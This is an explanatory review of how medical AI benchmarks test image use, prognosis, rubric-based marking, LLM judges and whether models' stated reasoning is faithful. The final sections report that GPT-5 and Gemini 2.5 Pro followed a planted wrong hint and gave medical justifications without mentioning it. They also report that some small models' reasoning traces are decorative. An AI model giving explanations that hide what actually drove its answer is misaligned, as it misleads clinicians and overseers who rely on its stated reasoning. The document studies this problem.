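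The researchers also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present and was still correct on 85% of the originals. But on 103 pairs of unedited images, each pair from one patient's colonoscopy, it did no better than the model they had started from.

This is a better test of whether a model looks at the relevant part of an image. It doesn't test whether the model combines the image with other evidence, because the model receives no patient history.

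### ClinHallu

*ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to locate the step where a model makes an error. It reuses 7,031 questions from four image datasets. The model must describe what it sees, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then combine the two. In one example, it must see that the fluid in a brain scan is bright, recall that fluid is bright in T2-weighted MRI scans and dark in T1-weighted ones, and conclude that the scan is T2-weighted.

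The team then replaces one or both of the first two steps with a reference version and lets the model continue. If its accuracy rises, the model's own version was probably causing errors. The table shows the average gains for 11 models, in percentage points.

| What the team supplied | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | MedFrameQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image description | 15.5 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
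| Correct knowledge | 4.6 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 33.4 |
| Both | 20.0 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 43.4 |

On VQA-RAD, the models mainly struggled to read the image, while on MedXpertQA they mainly lacked knowledge, so scores on two multimodal benchmarks can reflect different weaknesses. The size of the gains from supplying reference steps is less reliable, because a step may give the answer away. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the steps, and the team kept only those that supported the right answer.

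Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, made errors in 25.8% of its image descriptions but in only 2.3% of its final steps. But they judged the final step after giving the model a correct description and the correct knowledge, which left it little to get wrong. "Integration" in ClinHallu also means applying a medical rule to what the image shows, and many of the questions include no patient history that could change how a doctor reads the image.

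The results suggest that the problem Jin, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 persists. On the MedXpertQA questions, Gemini 3 Flash described the image wrongly 27.6% of the time but answered wrongly only 15.0% of the time, so on at least 12.6% of the questions it answered correctly despite a faulty description.

### MedBench v5

*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 63 tasks, 12 of them multimodal. Some of the 12 need only the image, such as reading the text in a picture of a report. Others require comparing several images, such as CT scans from different dates. MedDiffDx is the task closest to diagnosing a real patient. It presents a clinical case with more than one kind of data and asks for a differential diagnosis, with probabilities and supporting evidence.

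Claude Opus 4.7 had the best MedDiffDx score, 67.6 out of 100. GLM-5.1 scored 65.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 64.1, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at 64.0. But GLM and DeepSeek scored only about 1 out of 100 at reading text in images, where most of the others scored between 58 and 68. Unless those two results are on the wrong scale, the two models probably could not see the images. Their MedDiffDx scores would then be an accidental test of removing the images, and would suggest that the written part of the case is usually enough. The automated scores also agreed only weakly with human ratings across the benchmark, so gaps of a few points mean little.

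In a separate experiment, the team inserted a false statement into each of 15 multimodal cases to test whether models would notice the contradiction. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash detected all the contradictions, and GPT-5.5 detected 73%. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. Also, in the paper's example, a positive hepatitis B result contradicts other written results, so a model could find the conflict without looking at an image.

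### When the scan and the history disagree

Testing a model without the image, and then without the other evidence, can show whether a task needs both. *IMCBench* (2026) has a model discuss a skin problem with a simulated patient. Without the photograph, the model has to rely on the patient's description. Removing the medical history lowered the safety of the model's advice more than removing the photograph did, but it hardly affected accuracy, which here measures how well the model describes the skin. The task therefore uses both sources, but partly for separate purposes. A model can describe a rash from the photograph and check the history for drug allergies without either source changing how it interprets the other.

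*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the case of the woman whose scan and notes disagree. The researchers paired X-rays with histories from patients who had the opposite diagnosis. Swapping the history turned many correct answers into wrong ones, at rates from 31% for Janus-Pro to 66% for Gemini 3 Pro. Swapping the X-ray instead barely changed most models' accuracy. With only the X-ray, GPT-5 was right 67% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

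Relying more on the history is reasonable for a model that reads X-rays this poorly, as it would be for a doctor with a blurred scan and a clear history. But the doctor should also notice that the scan and the history don't match, and check whether the scan belongs to this patient or shows the correct leg. A score based only on the diagnosis gives no credit for that. To test it, a benchmark would have to include mismatched cases and accept "these do not match" as a correct answer.

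## How do benchmarks test prognosis?

Few benchmarks test prognosis. Most of the evidence comes from separate studies in which models forecast death or survival for past patients whose outcomes the researchers know.

A diagnosis is right or wrong at the moment a doctor makes it. The woman with the swollen calf either has a lung clot or doesn't, and a good enough scan can show which. Nobody can yet know whether she will be alive in 90 days, so the best possible prognosis is a probability. That probability depends on treatment, since a blood thinner improves her chances unless it makes her ulcer bleed again. Even her outcome can't show whether a forecast was right. If her doctor gives her a 10% chance of dying and she dies, the doctor may have misjudged her risk, or the estimate may have been right and she was among the 10% of such patients expected to die.

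### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y* (1 for death, 0 for survival) across all N patients. A lower score is better.

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

If the woman survives, a forecast of an 80% chance of death scores 0.8², or 0.64, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.3², or 0.09. If she dies, the scores are 0.04 and 0.49, so the 80% forecast does better. The score becomes informative only over many patients. If 30 of 100 similar patients die, a forecast of 80% for each of them averages 0.46 and a forecast of 30% averages 0.21. No other single forecast for all 100 would average lower than 30% does, so exaggerating the risk would not improve a model's score.

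The Brier score combines two abilities that researchers also measure separately. The first, discrimination, is the ability to rank patients by risk. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Across all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the AUROC is the share in which the patient who died had the higher forecast risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Studies of survival time use a similar measure, the c-index, which is based on how often the patient who died sooner had the higher forecast risk.

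Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match how often the events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of death will die. A model that doubled every correct risk, from 5% to 10% and from 20% to 40%, would still rank patients in the right order but would be poorly calibrated. Giving every patient the average risk would make a model well calibrated overall, but it couldn't rank patients by risk.

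Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't measure how well a model estimates probabilities, because a model that picks "survives" gets the same mark whether it puts the chance of survival at 51% or 99%. Sorting patients into risk groups doesn't measure this either if the answer key comes from experts. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, 11 models and eight clinicians sorted 30 vignettes into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Five models agreed with the key at least as well as the clinicians' pooled benchmark did. But the key was an agreed classification, so the study tested how well models apply a risk system. Testing whether their forecasts came true would require a record of who later fell ill.

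### Higher accuracy, worse ranking

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* that these measures can move in opposite directions. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether patients with one of 11 types of cancer would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. Each prompt contained the patient's discharge summary, and some also included the summaries and outcomes of five other patients, chosen either at random or for their similarity. They used the probability the model assigned to the answer meaning death as its forecast. Of the 5,666 test records, 912 (16.1%) belonged to patients who died within the 90 days.

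| What the model received | AUROC | Accuracy | Predicted to die | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone, first wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 69% | Not given |
| Summary alone, second wording | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% | 0.227 |
| Summary and five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% | 0.145 |
| Summary and five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% | 0.144 |

Adding other patients as examples raised accuracy and improved the Brier score, but the model ranked patients less well. It had predicted far too many deaths from the summary alone, and the examples made it predict fewer. Zhan and colleagues got a larger gain in accuracy, to 86.5%, by using the forecasts from the summary alone and setting a higher threshold for predicting death. Even that result is weak, because predicting survival for every patient would be right 83.6% of the time.

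The better Brier scores are not impressive either. We calculate from the study's death rates that giving every patient the average risk for their type of cancer would score about 0.13. That is better than every Brier score in the table, and it uses no other information about the patient.

After one change to the question's wording, the model predicted death for 36% of patients instead of 69%. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* reports similar instability in forecasts of death for intensive care patients with a brain haemorrhage, and urges caution in reading a model's figures as estimates of risk.

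The model ranked patients much better than it estimated probabilities. With only the summary and no training on these patients, it ranked them about as well as simple classifiers trained on hundreds of labelled records for each cancer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reached an AUROC of 0.871.

### What the record gives away

A test based on old records has to cut off each record at a fixed time, because later entries can reveal the outcome. A note about the woman's six-month check-up would show that she had survived. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, states that researchers must set a prediction time and exclude everything recorded after it. ClinicalBench similarly hides later parts of a hospital stay. Zhan and colleagues set the prediction time at discharge or when the summary became available, whichever came later, since doctors sometimes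 finish a summary after the patient has gone home.

Some clues to the outcome remain even with a correct cut-off. A discharge summary states where the patient is going, and 149 of the 176 test patients who went to a hospice died within 90 days. Zhan and colleagues kept these patients in their main analysis because a doctor would have the same information at that point. Without them, the AUROC for the summary alone fell from 0.858 to 0.840. This information doesn't come from the future, but it lets a model score better by repeating a forecast that the patient's doctors had already made. The review describes a subtler problem, in which a model learns from how often doctors take measurements. Worried doctors order more tests, so the number of tests can predict death whatever the results are.

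Patients also drop out of the records. If the woman moved abroad after a month, her hospital would know only that she had lived at least that long. Counting her as a survivor could make a good forecast look wrong, while leaving out everyone like her could distort the sample. Statisticians call her record censored, and survival methods use the month she is known to have lived without guessing what happened afterwards. Censoring hardly affected the 90-day forecasts, for which Zhan and colleagues had to exclude very few patients, but it matters much more for forecasts over ten or twenty years.

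A forecast can change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome used to score it, a problem that better record-keeping can't fix. Suppose a model wrongly gives the woman an 80% chance of dying and her doctors decide against intensive care. If she then dies, the forecast will look accurate. A correct warning can also look wrong if it leads her doctors to treat her sooner and she lives. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) warns that misuse of survival forecasts could contribute to clinicians or insurers denying care. Old records already contain this effect, since doctors acted on their own expectations. A benchmark could have models estimate the risk with and without a treatment, but each patient's record shows only one of the two outcomes.

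### Models against risk scores and specialists

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with random survival forests, a standard statistical method. They trained a separate forest for each of five cancers in each of two patient groups. GPT-5.6 Sol received only a written description of each patient. The table shows the average error in predicted survival time, adjusted for censored records.

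| Patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained forest |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 years | 6.58 years |
| Lung cancer, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 years | 2.16 years |
| Pancreatic cancer, Providence | 2.93 years | 2.77 years |
| Colorectal cancer, Providence | 7.71 years | 6.54 years |

This is a strong result for a model with no training on these patients, and memorization can't easily explain it because the Providence records are private. But both methods make large errors, and a patient deciding how to spend the next year would learn little from a forecast that is typically off by more than two years.

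The model was worse than the forests at ranking patients for every cancer in both groups. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its c-index was 0.75, meaning that it ranked three out of four comparable pairs of patients correctly, but the forest's was 0.82, even though the model's predicted times were closer. A model can keep its average error down by predicting the usual survival time for each cancer, even if it can't tell very well which patients will live longer. The model also tended to underestimate survival over longer periods. The paper reports in one passage that the model failed the calibration test for every cancer and in another that it passed for two, but either way its calibration was poor in most cases.

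Censoring also limits the comparison. More than half of the Providence patients with breast cancer were still alive after 20 years, so most of the survival times used to score the forecasts for this group were capped estimates. The true errors are probably larger than the reported ones.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared GPT-5.5 with two intensive care doctors at forecasting which of 216 patients with a burst blood vessel in the brain would later lose blood flow to part of it. They made forecasts at three points as information accumulated, and the model's AUROC was 0.703, 0.709 and 0.747. The study found the model non-inferior to the doctors, meaning that it ruled out the model's AUROC being more than 0.10 below theirs. That margin is generous, since it is larger than the 0.076 gap between the model's best result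 and the weakest established risk score. The best of those scores reached 0.716, and the model did not consistently beat them.

Models did better in some older, smaller studies. In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, GPT-4 forecast death within 90 days of a stroke with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.70 and 0.77 for two models trained for that purpose. Its lead over the better of the two could be due to chance. GPT-4's average forecast risk of death was 55.1% for patients who died and 31.5% for those who survived. We calculate that its average forecast across all patients would match the actual death rate only if about 41% had died, which would be unusually high for stroke. GPT-4 therefore probably overestimated the risk, as Qwen3-8B did, although it ranked patients well.

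A language model can also supply one part of a conventional score. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence Multimorbidity Score for Human–Machine Clinical Risk Stratification* describes one such score, which had a c-index of 0.810 in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The best of three survival models trained on the same raw data reached 0.778.

These studies use different patients, outcomes and time spans, so their figures can't be combined to rank models. Researchers share tests of diagnosis, such as MedCaseReasoning and SDBench, but have no commonly used equivalent for testing language models on prognosis.

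### Benchmarks for dated records

*EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a shared test, and it predates most medical uses of language models. It provides the coded records of 6,739 Stanford patients with 15 prediction tasks. Unlike the MIMIC databases, these records cover years of care and are not limited to emergency and intensive care patients. The tasks include forecasting new diagnoses, laboratory results, chest X-ray findings and hospital operational outcomes. EHRSHOT tests how well a system learns such tasks from a few labelled examples, not how well a chatbot answers questions about one patient. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) later used it to test how well language models convert records into a form that a prediction model can use.

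TIMER-Eval (called TIMER-Bench in Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can follow events over time in a patient's record. A language model wrote its 402 questions about records that span three and a half years on average. Three clinicians checked 100 of the questions and gave them average scores of 98 out of 100 for accuracy but 80 for how much reasoning about time they required. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about a patient's weight over the past year by reporting a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg, but that rise had happened in 2021, and the patient's weight had since fallen to 64 kg. The model answered 58% of the questions correctly, and 65% after training on similar ones. A model must get trends right to forecast well, but TIMER-Eval doesn't test forecasting itself, because its questions cover only events already in the record.

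MedCourse, one of the 63 tasks in MedBench v5, is closer to prognosis. The model must analyze how a patient's chronic disease is progressing, using their images and treatment records. GLM-5.1 had the best score, 73.2 out of 100, although it apparently could not read the benchmark's images. The marking compares the model's text with a reference answer, so a high score does not show that its predictions came true.

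In another MedBench task, MedOutcome, models predict whether a patient will be cured, improved, unchanged or dead. The nine leading general models scored between 45 and 50, but they scored between 94 and 98 on a task that requires clinical risk scores. They can evidently apply the standard formulas, and their low MedOutcome scores may partly reflect the role of chance in patients' outcomes, which keeps any forecaster from scoring 100. Ding and colleagues don't ask for a probability, so calibration and Brier scores can't be calculated. By their descriptions, only about four of the 63 MedBench tasks concern a patient's future.

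Two other benchmarks test skills related to prognosis. *ClinicalMC* (2026) requires models to reassess patients and make decisions as their condition changes during a hospital stay. *DeVisE* (2025) changes a patient's vital signs and checks whether the predicted risk of death moves in the right direction, which it did for most models. This check is useful because it doesn't require waiting for an outcome, but a model could pass it while overestimating every patient's risk.

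### When a later entry replaces an earlier one

No benchmark that Jiang and colleagues reviewed tests whether a model ignores an entry in a patient's record that a later one has replaced, though relying on the outdated entry can determine the forecast. Suppose a scan report in the woman's record says "probable lung cancer", and a biopsy two weeks later shows a harmless scar. A model could list both entries in the right order, pass TIMER-Eval's check on chronology, and still lower its estimate of her chances of survival because of the cancer.

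Jiang and colleagues propose checking both the order and the current status of events, but they have not built such a test. MamaBench, a benchmark for maternal and child health, has 217 pairs of cases that differ in one detail, and this design could be adapted for the test. A prognosis version could use two copies of the same record, one of which includes a biopsy result ruling out cancer, and measure whether the model's forecast becomes more favorable by a reasonable amount when the result is included.

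## Who marks a piece of reasoning, and does it show how the answer was reached?

Researchers can check a forecast against what happened to the patient, and a diagnosis against a biopsy. They have no similar check for whether an explanation is good, so someone has to read it and mark it. Two people may mark it differently, and even if they agree that it is good, it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

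### How far human markers agree

Medical educators had to work out how to mark reasoning long before they had language models to mark. The IDEA tool, published by Baker and colleagues in 2015, is a form for assessing the reasoning in medical students' hospital admission notes. It covers the summary of the case, the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the discussion of alternatives. A note on the woman with the swollen calf that read only "lung clot, start blood thinner" would get a poor mark despite naming the right disease, because it leaves out the reasoning behind the diagnosis.

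Jiang and colleagues report that agreement between markers, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.53 for how students reported the case, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. A figure of 0.53 means that roughly 53% of the variation in marks came from real differences between notes, and the rest from the markers and from chance. That is good enough for giving students feedback but not for deciding whether they pass. A revised version of the form, R-IDEA, reached 0.84 in 2022, with a margin of error from 0.74 to 0.90. The revision may not explain all of the improvement, since the two studies used different notes and different markers.

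Automating the form was harder. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, researchers trained models to apply R-IDEA to admission notes from two institutions. They found early on that the available models would struggle to distinguish explanations of the leading diagnosis from explanations of the alternatives, so they merged the two into one score. A doctor can't tell from that score alone which explanation her note lacked.

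### HealthBench and its negative points

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with many small ones. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics to score replies in 5,000 health conversations, which 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the replies, each worth positive or negative points, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones a reply meets.

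Suppose the woman with the swollen calf tells a chatbot that she has been breathless since the weekend and had a knee operation ten days ago. An invented rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells her to get emergency care today | +10 |
| Asks whether either leg is swollen or painful | +5 |
| Explains that surgery raises the risk of clots | +3 |
| Suggests waiting a few days to see if it passes | −8 |

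A reply that sends her to hospital and explains the risk scores 13 of 18 points, or 72%. A reply that asks about her legs, explains the risk and then suggests waiting scores zero, because it gains 8 points and loses 8. Reasoning recall has no penalty for harmful or false statements. But the rubric penalises only the harms its writers thought to include.

A reply can also earn the 10 points for emergency care without giving a reason. HealthBench therefore measures the quality of medical advice more directly than it measures reasoning.

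OpenAI followed it in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7.

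OpenAI wrote the test and entered its own models, which is a reason for caution. But the choice of conversations probably did not favour the models, because about a third came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, and the benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

The scoring is a more likely source of bias, because rubrics can favour long, complete answers over a doctor's brief ones, as with Zhao and colleagues' laboratory reports. Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports another study run by OpenAI, in which a panel of physicians compared replies directly and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above other physicians'. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals.

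### Which criteria the models fail

Two replies with the same total score can differ greatly in safety, depending on which points they miss. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) studied this in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and experts marked three models' answers.

| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
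|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The models met most of the trivial criteria but only a minority of the critical ones, which Ismail and colleagues call an inversion of clinical priority. The table supports a weaker claim, because the models did about as badly on criteria of weight 3 and 4 as on the critical ones, so importance itself made little difference. They did better only on the ten trivial criteria, some of which probably concern layout and following instructions, which the models did almost perfectly. Their answers were well organized but lacked much of the clinical content, whether it was vital or only fairly important.

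The scores are low partly because the team kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60% on it. All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria (51%), and 33 of those 55 come from one case, a woman pregnant with twins who had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Without that case, all three missed the same 22 of 70 (31%).

Some of the misses are plainly failures of reasoning. One patient was admitted with heart failure, but a blood marker of heart strain had since fallen from 1240 to 680, which counts against continuing fluid overload. All three models still gave heart failure as the diagnosis.

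Others are more debatable. In the pregnancy case, the rubric required the models to call labetalol, a blood pressure drug, a relative contraindication in asthma, meaning that a doctor should weigh its risks before using it. The models ruled it out entirely and lost the mark. Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received the drug intravenously during their hospital stay for delivery, but most did not. No doctors answered the five cases, and some might have ruled out labetalol too.

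### Marking single steps

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 complex questions in ten medical fields. Experts wrote a step-by-step solution to each question. An LLM judge compares the model's reasoning with the experts' solution and gives credit for the intermediate points.

For example, a model might be asked whether a clear leg ultrasound rules out a lung clot. The expert's marking points might be that many lung clots start in the legs, that the whole clot may already have moved to the lung, and that a clear scan therefore makes a lung clot less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model that answered only "no" would be right but earn little credit. However, a model that reached the answer by another sound route, such as using figures for how often the scan misses clots, might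 also lose credit.

Jiang and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlated strongly with experts' scores, a result they treat as promising but not settled. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the scores agree, because a judge that scored every answer 20 points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

Covering the expected points doesn't make an answer correct either. On ExpertLongBench, a set of expert writing tasks in nine fields including medicine, models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items on average. The best model's F1 score, which also depends on getting those items right, was 33.4%.

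### How much agreement is chance

Ismail and colleagues also used the three models as judges. The models' marks matched the experts' on 92.8–94.6% of the criteria. To interpret this figure, we need to know how often two markers would agree by chance.

Suppose a doctor and an LLM judge agree on 90% of criteria, and each says "met" 85% of the time. If they marked at random at those rates, both would say "met" on 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, of the criteria, and both would say "not met" on 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. They would agree on 74.5% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 25.5% they achieved:

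> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
>
> κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

If the judge and the doctor each marked only half the criteria as "met", the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. If the doctor marked 85% as "met", a judge that marked every criterion "met" would agree 85% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

Some real judges are too lenient. For *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, researchers tested five judges on 6,853 items that physicians had already marked, 77% of them as met. The largest open models too often marked items as met when physicians had not, so they would overlook many omissions. GPT-5 was too strict, marking items as met at a rate nearly 19 percentage points below the physicians'.

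Physicians don't agree especially well with one another. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the items. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so replacing the harshest and most lenient markers would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer test cases might therefore help, but only a little, because these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

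The table compares these figures with those from two other medical benchmarks. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese version of HealthBench, and *NPCBench* (2026) covers the care of patients with a cancer of the upper throat. The kappas marked "about" are calculated from the published agreement and the share of criteria met, assuming both markers said "met" equally often.

| Who marked | Agreement | Kappa |
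|---|---|---|
| Physicians, HealthBench | About 78% | About 0.38 |
| Two physicians, JHealthBench-L | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Four LLM judges against physicians, NPCBench | 70.5–77.8% | 0.39–0.55 |
| Three LLM judges against experts, Ismail and colleagues | 92.8–94.6% | About 0.85–0.89 |

The Japanese physicians agreed slightly less often than the HealthBench physicians but had a higher kappa, because their marks were split more evenly between "met" and "not met". Kappa can therefore be low on a benchmark where models meet most criteria, even if the markers are careful. For this reason, *EvidenceAgentBench* also reports other measures, including macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

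By that measure, LLM judges do about as well as doctors. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against physicians' marks. In *MeditronFO* (2026), another judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same marks, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. A hospital could reasonably use such a judge in place of a single physician, but the judge's marks would still reflect the physicians' disagreements. Scores from different judges also aren't interchangeable. Gemma marked one model 6.4 points lower on part of HealthBench than OpenAI had.

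The very high agreement in Ismail and colleagues' study may be inflated. When at least two of the three judges disagreed with the expert clinician, the team asked the clinician to review the criterion again. If the published figures were calculated after that review, any judgements the clinician changed will have raised them.

### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on three general, non-medical benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two replies, raw agreement with humans was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, agreed with humans 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

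That gap applies only to MT-Bench, although Jiang and colleagues cite it as a general finding. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement explains only part of the MT-Bench gap. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one-third, and 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the rest probably arises because their agreement figure leaves out pairs that the human markers called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them.

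The audit also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge that does well on one kind of task needs to be checked again on another. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when the test was repeated, but it chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time. Checking only whether its verdicts were repeatable would have missed this bias. The bias can't arise when a judge marks one reply against one criterion, as in HealthBench.

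*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its agreement with human markers, measured by kappa, fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. A model judge may therefore be reliable on ordinary text but miss the errors it is most needed to find.

Better instructions may not bring LLM judges closer to human judgments. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which judges agreed with one another much more when they used yes-or-no checklists than when they used rating scales. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric increased agreement among LLM judges without bringing them closer to humans.

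### Taking away one step at a time

All these methods assess the text of the explanation. An explanation is faithful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and even careful marking cannot establish that. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and observe what the model does.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers depended on their stated reasoning, using 100 MedQA questions and three models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to give an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The team then blanked out one quotation at a time, asked the question again and counted the step as causal if the answer changed. Only 10–12% of steps were causal.

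Afolabi and colleagues think this suggests that the model often wrote its explanation to fit an answer it had reached in some other way. But a model that reasons well could produce the same result. In the exam version of the swollen-calf case, a model might quote "Her left calf is swollen and tender". If those words are removed, the question still describes sudden breathlessness ten days after a knee replacement, with clear lungs and a normal X-ray. A good doctor would still choose the lung clot, even if the calf had been part of their reasoning.

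The blanked-out finding may also appear elsewhere in the question. In the paper's example, about a baby with an immune disorder, the team removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence says the baby has been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. Multiple-choice options also make the answer less likely to change when a finding is removed, because the model only has to rate its diagnosis slightly more plausible than four others.

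Removing steps lowered GPT-5's average accuracy from 92% to 90%, which contradicts another claim by Afolabi and colleagues, that removal helped more often than it harmed. Removals corrected the model's answer 31% of the time when it was wrong and spoiled it 5% of the time when it was right. But the model had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so the harm was greater overall.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted the written steps themselves, instead of the findings they quote, and reported an even lower figure: removing any one step changed the answer to fewer than 2% of 486 medical questions. This result is hard to interpret, because a model can need its reasoning as a whole but almost none of the individual steps. In the same paper, writing out its reasoning raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on mathematics problems by 94 percentage points, yet only about 1% of the steps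 were necessary.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) offers stronger evidence that some small models' traces don't show how they reached their answers. When researchers changed a clinically meaningful detail in a question, the trace mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time. Corrupting the trace hardly affected most models' accuracy, and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored more than 10 points higher when they didn't write one. Larger reasoning models may behave differently.

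### Following a hint without mentioning it

In their most telling experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

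The hint caused most of the wrong answers here, since the models answered the same questions correctly without it. GPT-5 and Gemini nevertheless gave medical reasons and didn't mention the hint. A simple text search for mentions of the hint may have missed a few subtle ones, but it can't have missed enough to change the result. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. A model might also reasonably treat a user's hint as an instruction, though that could justify following the hint more than it justifies leaving it out of the explanation.

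*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) partly defends such explanations, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint because it can leave out one influence and still describe others that mattered. The paper also considers a different test, which makes the model unlearn a reasoning step and then checks whether its answer changes when it responds without writing a trace. This requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't run it on the leading commercial models.

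### Is an explanation worth marking if it came afterwards?

Jiang and colleagues propose to score "expressed" clinical reasoning, meaning what a response shows, and to study faithfulness separately. Medicine largely assesses doctors this way. Markers using R-IDEA score what a doctor wrote in her admission note, and they can't know whether she considered heart failure before diagnosing a clot or only added it while writing the note. If the note gives accurate findings that support the diagnosis, a colleague can check and act on them. On this view, a sound justification from a model deserves the same credit, whatever process produced it.

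The opposing view is that an unfaithful explanation can't help anyone foresee the next error. Suppose a triage nurse has written "probable chest infection" in the woman's record. A model might adopt that diagnosis because of the note, then justify it with her breathlessness and rapid breathing. Her doctor would read a plausible argument for pneumonia, with nothing to suggest that the model would have argued for a clot if the nurse had written "probable clot". If the nurse was right, the explanation would get full marks, and the model's reliance on the note would go unnoticed until it led to an error with a later patient.

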